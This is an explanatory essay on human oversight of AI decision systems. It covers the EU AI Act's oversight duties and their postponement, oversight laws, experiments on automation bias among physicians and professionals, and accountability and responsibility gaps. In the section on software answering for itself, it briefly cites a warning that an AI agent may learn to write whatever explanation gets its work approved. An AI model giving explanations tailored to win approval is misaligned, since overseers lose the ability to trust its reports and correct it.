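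### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has detailed oversight rules for systems it classifies as high-risk. Its Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Annex I lists safety laws for products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, and AI in those products can also be high-risk. The head-scan tool would normally belong to this second group because it is a medical device. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider, and an organisation that uses it, such as the hospital, a deployer.

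Paragraph 1 of the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in both normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, particularly risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. Oversight is therefore an additional safeguard, and a provider can't use it to excuse a badly made system.

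Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For instance, the provider of the head-scan tool could program it to reject blurred images or instruct hospitals to have someone check every image for blur. The second option moves the work, and its cost, to the hospital.

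Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Sterz and colleagues compared a nearly identical earlier version with their own conditions.

| What the provider must enable overseers to do | With the head-scan tool | Matching condition |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor its operation | know that it can miss small bleeds, and notice if it misses more | epistemic access |
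| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | remember that a low score makes a bleed easier to overlook | epistemic access and self-control |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | know what a probability of 3 per cent means | epistemic access |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | diagnose a bleed that the tool missed | causal power and self-control |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system safely | switch the tool off and read scans unaided | causal power and self-control |

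The Act has no direct equivalent of fitting intentions, since it regulates people's actions, not their motives. The prospect of heavy fines at least gives companies a reason to comply.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other available evidence that should lead a person to reject it. Point (b) places a duty on the provider, not the radiologist, to supply the system in a way that enables her to stay aware of this tendency. A provider might argue that an on-screen warning is enough, and the Act sets no limit on how often overseers may wrongly agree with a system. Sterz and colleagues also thought it odd to single out automation bias when other biases, tiredness and poor motivation can do similar damage.

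They also noticed that the list covers the system's output but never mentions its input. If someone has loaded last year's scan by mistake, a radiologist could interpret the tool's score correctly and still send a bleeding patient home. They found the list a loose collection, with items as concrete as a stop button and as vague as proper understanding. European standards bodies are supposed to add detail. But if a dispute goes to court, judges will have to decide whether the oversight was "effective", and the Act gives them little guidance.

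Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on security cameras with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each missed one false match in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one in 100. The gain would be much smaller if the same poor image misled them both. According to the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people may come from different organisations, and one may be the system's operator.

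The two-person rule has a large exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which applies where the rule is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A shop might need two people to confirm a match before it turns a customer away, while the police might need only one before arresting someone. This is hard to reconcile with the rule's purpose, since a wrongful arrest is usually much worse than being turned away from a shop.

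### What deployers must do

A provider can give overseers a good interface, but it can't make a hospital free up their time. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It may otherwise organise the work as it likes. "Support" could well include time, but the article sets no minimum, so a hospital and a regulator could disagree about whether ten seconds per scan is lawful.

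Article 26 also includes several duties of systemic and compliance oversight. Deployers must monitor how the system operates and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think using it as instructed may create a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and deployers of Annex III systems must tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Public authorities may not use a system that is not in the EU's register.

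When the police use software to identify someone from recorded footage, they also may not make a decision that harms that person legally based on the match alone. This limit partly makes up for the exception to the two-person rule, but it leaves open how much other evidence the police need.

### When the rules start to apply

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for Annex III systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before the deadline. Annex III systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in Annex I products has until 2 August 2028. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delay at 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I. The European Union said it postponed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

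The amendments left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but narrowed their reach. The Commission can now limit Article 14 for certain Annex I products if other safety laws protect people at least as well, and machinery will get separate rules. The amendments also weakened a general duty to educate staff about AI. Organisations must support their staff's learning but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

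The most disputed part exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole model, so a company that lawfully sells one copy before the deadline can go on selling identical copies later. A private employer might therefore never have to bring old software up to standard. Systems intended for public authorities, such as benefits offices, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

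Before the vote, Soares (2026) reported objections to this arrangement in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called it "a loophole". Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, pointed out that hiring software sold before December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, feared that companies would rush risky systems onto the market to avoid the cost of complying.

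There is a reasonable case for some exemption, because companies that followed the law when they designed a product would otherwise have to redesign or certify it again. AI products also change often, so many may lose their exemption within a few years. But the exemption gives companies a reason to avoid improvements. Suppose a supplier discovers that its hiring software undervalues women, and that fixing this requires a significant redesign. The redesign would bring the software under the whole Act. If the supplier left it alone, discrimination law would still apply, but a rejected applicant would have to find out about the bias and prove it.

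### Three forms of oversight rule

Governments wrote rules on human oversight for years before the AI Act. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other documents and sorted them by their main requirement. His survey covers only real-time oversight, meaning human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result. The way he searched also affected the totals, since ten of the documents concern American risk scores used in criminal justice and child welfare.

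| Central demand | Documents | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decisions made "solely" by automated means, or safeguards for them | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | how much a person has to contribute |
| Human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions | when people should disagree with the system, and whether they will |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | what counts as meaningful |

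The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

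Leila, whose van loan the bank's software refused, could use this right herself, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act mainly creates duties for companies. But she would have to know about the right and wait for a review without a van. Green similarly criticizes the twelve policies in this group that expressly include a right to human intervention, because they leave it to people to ask for help after a decision has harmed them, and many will not know how.

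The word "solely" also makes the rule easier to evade. The bank could employ a clerk to confirm 400 refusals in a seven-hour day, spending about a minute on each. A human would then formally have made every decision. European data protection regulators said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the British regulator said in 2020 that rubber-stamping a decision does not take it outside Article 22. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it.

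Even a strict reading of "solely" leaves out many controversial systems. In criminal justice and child welfare, software usually advises a judge or social worker who makes the final decision, so these rules never apply. The European Commission has also proposed changes to Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that they would move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a draft compromise between member states then appeared to drop the change.

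Policies that emphasise discretion do cover software that only gives advice. In 2021, Canada's directive required a human to make the final decision whenever a federal agency's decision was likely to have a high or very high impact on people. American courts have relied on discretion too. The supreme courts of Indiana in 2010 and Wisconsin in 2016 allowed judges to consider risk scores in sentencing, on the understanding that they would decide for themselves how much weight to give the scores.

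Discretion is mostly what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. A judge who is free to reject a risk score may be unable to tell which scores are wrong. She may also reject accurate scores out of prejudice, and a rule that only protects her discretion would allow this.

Some documents call for "meaningful" human input, which is meant to exclude cases like the clerk with 400 refusals. They include the European expert group's 2019 guidelines and the first proposal for the AI Act. Green found that these documents broadly agree on what meaningful oversight involves. Reviewers need to understand how the algorithm works and have the competence and authority to disagree with it, and they should weigh all the relevant information without depending on its advice. But none of the documents defines "meaningful" precisely enough to settle whether a particular arrangement qualifies.

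More recent American measures combine these approaches. Colorado's AI law, as enacted in 2024, let people appeal certain harmful decisions, with human review where technically feasible. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to provide human oversight suited to "high-impact" uses of AI and, where appropriate, timely human review for people who appeal. "Suited" raises the same difficulty as "meaningful". Washington State's 2020 law is somewhat more specific, because it requires trained reviewers with the authority to change a decision, but a trained official who glances at two photographs and agrees with the software might still satisfy it.

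## Does human oversight catch mistakes and unfairness?

In experiments, people who review an AI system's output catch some mistakes but miss many others, and they also change answers that were right. Laws like the EU's AI Act rely on reviewers to notice when the output is wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) counts oversight as effective only if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". To meet that standard, reviewers have to correct more mistakes than they introduce, or at least correct more serious ones.

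### How review changes the error rate

Suppose an AI system gives wrong answers in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *d* of those errors, but she also wrongly overturns a share *f* of the right answers. The errors left at the end are the ones she missed plus the ones she introduced:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose the benefits office's software decides 1,000 claims. Its reviewer corrects half of the errors (*d* = 50 per cent) and overturns one in 25 of the right decisions (*f* = 4 per cent).

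| Software's error rate | Errors before review | Corrected | Introduced | Errors after review | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 100 | 32 | 132 | 13.2% |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 36 | 86 | 8.6% |
| 5% | 50 | 25 | 38 | 63 | 6.3% |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | about 40 | about 45 | about 4.5% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but as the software improves, she has fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to overturn by mistake. Her review leaves overall accuracy unchanged when the software's error rate, *e*, equals *f*/(*d* + *f*), which is about 7.4 per cent here. If the software were wrong only 1 per cent of the time, she would have to overturn fewer than about one correct decision in 200 to improve accuracy. So the more reliable a system is, the harder it is to justify case-by-case review on accuracy alone.

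A reviewer who accepts everything has a *d* and an *f* of zero and leaves the error rate unchanged. Complete automation bias therefore makes review useless, but it doesn't make the results less accurate than the software's own, because that can only happen when a reviewer overturns right answers.

The model weights every mistake equally, but an office doesn't have to. If the office thought wrongly stopping a payment was ten times worse than wrongly making one, it could have someone review only the stopped payments and accept that the reviewer would let a few false claims through.

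### Are people and AI better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large difference, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of these experiments resembled case-by-case review.

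The results depended heavily on who was better at the task to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. One team of researchers used the same set-up for two very different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
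| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

The AI was wrong 27 per cent of the time in both tasks, so the difference comes from what people did with its answers. To raise accuracy from 73 to 90 per cent on the birds, they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors. On the hotel reviews, they must have overturned at least four of every 73 right answers, and more if they corrected any errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This hypothesis would explain why people who could hardly recognise a fake review were poor at checking software that was better at it.

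The 2024 analysis looked more encouraging when restricted to experiments from 2022 and 2023, where it found no overall effect in either direction (*Confirmation bias*, 2025). But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did a similar analysis for generative AI and found much the same pattern as the full 2024 analysis. It used AI agents to find and read the papers, and collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 of them. Combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone.

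The second figure is based on only 171 comparisons, because most of the experiments never tested the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also personally checked only small samples of the agents' work. They did find better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. In 2024 they had found only three experiments that divided the work in advance, too few to draw a conclusion.

According to Medical Economics, a 14 August essay in the medical journal JAMA used evidence of this kind to argue that where AI consistently outperforms doctors, it will also outperform doctors who work with AI. Physicians who oversee it might then make care worse. Whether this is an argument against oversight depends on the alternative. If the law or public opinion requires a person to decide, the choice is between a person with AI and a person without it, and the person with AI usually does better. If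 the software could lawfully decide alone, as IDx-DR does when it refers patients with diabetic eye disease, a hospital needs a reason other than average accuracy to add a reviewer.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Averages over many cases can hide what happens when the AI is wrong. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues studied this in a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians had correct recommendations for every case, and the other half had recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six.

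NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Three doctors then scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. The group with correct advice averaged 84.9 per cent, and the group with some wrong advice averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large.

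The trial also allows a rough estimate of *d* and *f*. Physicians with correct advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, and those with some wrong advice did so in 76.1 per cent. If the second group did as well as the first on its three clean cases, it was right in about 62 per cent of the cases with planted errors, which gives an estimate for *d*. By this estimate, the physicians avoided most of the errors, though some may have done so only because they never looked at the advice. The first group was wrong in 9.5 per cent of cases even though correct advice was available, which gives an estimate for *f*. With these values, review improves on the AI's own answers only if the AI is wrong in more than about 13 per cent of cases. A trial with 44 people and six cases is too small to give a precise figure, but an *f* of 4 per cent does not look too pessimistic.

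The trial may show the effect of bad information in general rather than automation bias, since a doctor with a faulty textbook might have done just as badly. Neither group worked without AI, and nobody received the same errors from a human colleague, so the trial can't separate trust in machines from trust in plausible advice. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because warning doctors about automation won't help much if they would believe the same mistake from any source.

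Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. For every physician, the advice contained errors in three of the cases. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. That group scored 7.6 points higher. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be anywhere from slight to large.

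The ratings averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. Other machines therefore helped find the errors, and the physicians decided what to do about the warnings. This seems a sensible division of labour, but it will fail whenever the models all make the same mistake. The physicians also saw both kinds of information together, so the trial can't show which helped.

### Can reviewers learn that a system is wrong?

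A reviewer who misses an error today might still notice over several months that a system is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would learn this from their patients' outcomes. In the first of two online experiments, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with a rare disease, one at a time, and saw each result immediately. An AI system had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it.

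The physicians gave the drug to 89 per cent of the patients labelled "high" but only 56 per cent of those labelled "low". They therefore treated about ten fewer patients out of 30 in the "low" group, and so about five fewer recovered. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group, when the correct rating was 50 for both.

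In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70 per cent of patients recovered whether they took it or not. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78 per cent of the "high" patients and 37 per cent of the "low" ones. They rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47, when the correct rating was zero. A doctor who treats most patients and sees most of them recover can easily credit the drug, because she sees few untreated patients to compare them with.

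Vinas and colleagues acknowledged that their task was artificial. The physicians knew only each patient's label and outcome, and nobody had told them whether anyone had tested the AI. A real doctor would have a medical history, and would reasonably assume that somebody had validated the tool before the hospital bought it. But this strengthens the case for systemic oversight. One doctor with 60 patients has to compare outcomes in her head while she treats them, whereas a hospital analyst with everybody's records could compare recovery rates with and without the drug for each label and see within minutes that the labels were worthless.

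### Does it help to tell reviewers that they are responsible?

Liu and Wu tested whether reviewers take more care when they know they will answer for mistakes. In their study, *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, published in July 2026, 96 physicians in China worked through ten cases adapted from the national medical licensing exam. For each case, the physicians gave their own diagnosis, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then change their diagnosis if the two disagreed. Liu and Wu varied what the physicians read about responsibility.

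| What the physicians read | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility (control group) | 59.2% |
| They were fully responsible | 59.6% |
| They shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers | 49.6% |
| A reminder about responsibility whenever they and the AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference to their accuracy. Sharing responsibility clearly made their confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. It may also have lowered their accuracy, though this result could be due to chance. Liu and Wu thought that the physicians might have left some of the thinking to the AI, but did not measure how responsible anyone felt.

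The shared-responsibility and reminder groups both changed their diagnoses more often after seeing the AI's advice, but only the reminder group ended up more accurate than the control group. Changing diagnoses more often is therefore not a sign of better judgement. The reminders appear only when the physician and the AI disagree, so nothing prompts the physician to look again if both make the same mistake.

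Each group had only 24 physicians, and physicians who heed a reminder for ten cases may ignore it after a thousand. Liu and Wu also compared the groups with each other, not with GPT-5.2 alone, so the trial doesn't show that any of these arrangements did better than the AI.

### Do reviewers make decisions fairer?

Discrimination is harder to catch than a wrong diagnosis, because a single decision rarely reveals it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied it for the European Commission in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also received a loan, which tripled in value, and decided how much to return to the lender.

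The researchers used these results to train two kinds of AI system. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI ignored both. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. Of the professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 had the fair AI's recommendations and 477 had the generic AI's. They earned more if the applicants they chose did more sums or repaid more money. The researchers told the people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

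The professionals did not follow either system closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, despite the warning. This weak influence was still enough to change who benefited:

| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | favoured women | no clear bias | favoured men |
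| Nationality | favoured Germans | still favoured Germans | favoured Germans |

The fair AI removed the gender bias, which human review of the generic AI had not done. It did not remove the professionals' own bias about nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that people had overridden the fair AI to favour the kinds of applicant they preferred, and had followed the generic AI more often when it matched their preferences. They called this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

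Another of their results makes this reading less certain. They had asked the professionals beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred, and those preferences influenced choices about as much with either AI as with none. If people had overridden the AI mainly to get their own way, one might expect their preferences to matter more when there was advice to reject. It seems more likely that they chose much as they would have alone, with the AI influencing them slightly.

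Ignoring the AI's advice seems to have cost the hiring professionals money. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report, shows that those who worked alone picked applicants who completed 59.1 sums on average, no better than if they had chosen at random. With either AI, the average was 59.9. It would have been 64.8 if they had always followed the generic AI, and 61.2 if they had always followed the fair one. But these figures probably overstate how well the AIs choose, because the researchers had trained both systems on the same applicants that the professionals had to judge.

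The professionals also saw the same six facts about each applicant as the generic AI did, so they had no extra knowledge to contribute. In interviews afterwards, participants said they could judge individual cases better than an AI could, especially qualities such as how someone comes across in an interview, but the experiment gave them no chance to show this. They also said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concluded that individual oversight is not enough, and that organisations should monitor the decisions people make with AI.

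Green cites several studies of American judges that support the same conclusion. The judges see software's estimate of how risky it would be to release a defendant before trial. They often overrule recommendations to release people, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Judges have information that the software lacks, such as what they hear in court, but they use that information unequally.

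### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green thought policies on human oversight had two flaws. The first is that most evidence suggests people can't do what the policies ask of them. He drew on the research about judges and on older studies of automation, which found that training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Explanations often fail to help, and can even make people trust a wrong recommendation more. Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2026 analysis that people improved more with AI when it gave explanations, but that doesn't show they caught its errors. Green also cited the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. An organisation usually automates a task because the machine does it better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to check the machine.

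The second flaw follows from the first. If officials believe a reviewer will catch the errors, they may adopt software they would otherwise reject. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief admitted the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Even a reviewer who caught half its errors would have left nearly half the matches wrong. Green thinks that if an agency doesn't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it. Relying on reviewers also shifts the blame onto junior staff.

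He found a similar problem in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling on risk scores. The court allowed a judge to consider the score partly because the sentence would have been the same without it. But a score is only useful if it changes some sentences, and then it needs a stronger safeguard than a reminder that judges have discretion. Even a good reviewer can't fix software whose purpose is unjust, and catching more of the software's errors would only make it easier to defend.

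Green proposed "institutional oversight" instead, which would begin before an agency starts to use an algorithm. The agency would first have to show in writing that the use is acceptable, because Green thinks some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, should be banned. It would then consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous, public tests. A well-tested algorithm could make routine decisions mostly by itself. Where a decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is poor, people should decide without it. In cases between these, people should use the algorithm only if experiments show that it improves their decisions.

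If the plan relied on reviewers, the agency would have to test them too, ideally first with ordinary people in a laboratory and then with the staff who would do the work. It would also have to plan how to monitor them afterwards, for example by checking whether their overrides differ by race. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the written case. Green's model for a city was Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. For state and federal agencies, he suggested the existing process of publishing a proposed regulation and answering the public's comments.

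This puts the burden of proof on the people who choose the software and can change it. But the process is demanding, and nobody requires the same proof from the human decision-makers whom the software would assist. If caseworkers wrongly reject 15 per cent of claims and reviewed software would wrongly reject 8 per cent, more claimants are wrongly rejected during every month of hearings. An agency might also write its own evaluation to get the answer it wants, though independent testing would help with that. A council could approve discriminatory software because most voters don't mind it, and courts would still have to deal with those cases.

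### When review does help

Green noted an exception to this pattern. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which families to investigate, and an evaluation found that they were able to override many of its errors. As with the bird photographs, people can be good reviewers when they are good at the task. It also helps if they know something that the software doesn't. If a benefits official phones a claimant and learns that she was in hospital when she missed an appointment, the official has a reason to overturn the decision, rather than just a second opinion from rereading the same form.

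Green cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. But the physicians in Liu and Wu's study all worked this way, and most of the groups still did poorly. This approach also saves less time, since the reviewer has to do the whole task herself.

Even for a fairly reliable system, an office can make review worthwhile by choosing which cases to check. Suppose the software that makes 50 errors in 1,000 claims can flag 100 doubtful claims that contain 30 of those errors. The same reviewer as before would correct 15 of the 30 and wrongly overturn about three of the other 70 decisions. That leaves about 38 errors, compared with 50 with no review and 63 if she reviewed every claim. She would also have ten times as long for each claim. She would not see the 20 errors among the unflagged claims, so the office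 would still need appeals and regular audits to find them.

All of this depends on knowing how good the reviewers are, and an office can test this much as Qazi and colleagues did. It can mix claims with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary work, some with planted errors and some without, and count how many errors the reviewers correct and how many right decisions they overturn. The test claims would have to be copies, so that no real claimant loses money.

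## What can human oversight add if it does not make decisions more accurate?

A benefits office that tests its reviewers this way may find that they introduce more errors than they correct. Accuracy would then be a reason to stop the reviews. The main argument for keeping some kind of human oversight anyway is about accountability:

1. Whoever makes a serious decision about people owes them an answer and, if the decision was wrong, a remedy.
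2. Only people and institutions can owe anyone an answer or a remedy.
3. They can provide these only if they were able to understand and change what the system did.
4. So someone must oversee the system.

Even a very accurate system is sometimes wrong, and somebody has to deal with the people it was wrong about. The argument for oversight therefore doesn't depend on people making better decisions than software. But each premise is open to question, and it isn't obvious how much oversight the conclusion requires.

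### What counts as an answer and a remedy

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) reviews how different fields define accountability. The process usually has three phases: those who acted explain what they did, the other side questions the explanation, and then somebody reaches a judgement and may impose a penalty. The paper also lists four kinds of remedy.

Suppose the office's software wrongly stops Tom's rent money, and his landlord evicts him. Redress would mean paying Tom what he should have had. Compensation would cover the harm of losing his home. A sanction might be a penalty for a manager who had ignored warnings about the software. A guarantee of non-repetition would mean changing the software or the office's procedures so that nobody else is evicted for the same reason. Greater accuracy helps only with non-repetition, because it reduces the number of people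 who will need a remedy but doesn't provide one to Tom.

The first premise is most convincing when people had a right to what they lost. Tom was legally entitled to the money, so the office owes it to him even if no other system would have made fewer mistakes. A bank also makes a mistake when it turns down a customer who would have repaid, but nobody has a general right to a loan, so the bank may owe the customer only an explanation. Accountability also has drawbacks. Cranefield and Oren cite research suggesting that people who expect to be held accountable become more cautious. A caseworker might refuse a deserving claim because a mistaken payment would be harder to defend.

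### Could software answer for itself?

Cranefield and Oren asked what it would take for AI agents to give accounts, demand them from others and learn from the process. An agent could do much of this, such as recording why it stopped Tom's payment, answering his questions and accepting a corrected procedure. But it owns nothing it could use to compensate him, and only the office can reinstate his claim. Legislators could change that, so the second premise describes current law and practice more than a permanent fact about machines.

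An account from an AI agent is also worth little unless somebody can check it. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, warned that an agent may learn to write whatever explanation gets its work approved. He proposed that every important decision come with a condition that would have reversed it, stated so that a third party can test it. "We stopped your payment because we have no record of a reason for missing your appointment" meets this requirement because Tom can produce a letter from the hospital, whereas "Your claim had a high risk profile" gives no condition that anyone could test.

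### Is anyone responsible for a machine that learns?

The third premise requires people who could have understood and changed what the system did. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that there may be no such people for machines that learn. He held that it is fair to blame someone only if they had control, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. With ordinary products, the instructions pass control from the manufacturer to the user. A user who burns down the house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

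Matthias's example of a machine that breaks this pattern is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting, which costs his company a lot of money. The building's owner used the lift as instructed. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own behaviour since leaving the factory. A machine that learns by trial and error is also bound to make some errors. Matthias concluded that nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, and called this a responsibility gap.

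He also doubted that supervision could close it. Some machines act too fast for a person to follow, and others have information that the operator lacks. Software that looks for lung cancer in places with no pathologist is also hard to supervise, since a clinic with an expert to check every result would not need the software.

The usual reply is that makers and deployers are still liable. The lift's manufacturer couldn't predict this particular delay, but it knew there would be delays and chose to sell the lift. Matthias conceded that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he set this aside as a different point, although it is the main issue for somebody who wants compensation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, note that strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal control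 over events, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A court can therefore make a company pay compensation for harm even when nobody deserves blame for it.

That depends on the law. The EU's 2024 directive on product liability covers software, but only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help someone whose only loss was a wrongly refused loan.

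So compensation does not depend on the third premise, but the other remedies do. An official has to find out that Tom's payment should not have stopped before correcting the mistake, and has to be able to change the software before promising that the mistake won't happen again. A sanction is fair only if the manager could have prevented the harm.

### Blame without control

Organisations can also make the opposite mistake and blame someone who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology.

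One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe that started it, and the designers had built a control room that gave misleading information.

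The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had a safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had cut the number of staff in each test car from two to one. People watch badly when almost nothing happens for hours, and Uber was better placed than she was to plan for that.

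A law that requires a person to approve every decision can easily create moral crumple zones, in which people take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. A bank can name the clerk who confirms 400 loan refusals a day as the person responsible, but the clerk has no time to find mistakes. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warned that such arrangements keep accountability in name while removing the conditions for it. In his research, people who received direct answers from an AI relied on it more over time and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. Clerks can rarely change how an organisation makes its decisions, so an organisation that wants somebody to answer for those decisions should choose a person who can.

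### Control without approving every decision

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that choose their own targets. People use it partly because being in the loop is not enough, as when someone's whole job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to say what kind of control makes it fair to hold people responsible, and proposed two necessary conditions for it.

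The first is *tracking*. The system's behaviour has to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and facts, and change if those changed. Their example is software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It did well on the test photographs, but it was tracking the wrong thing and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

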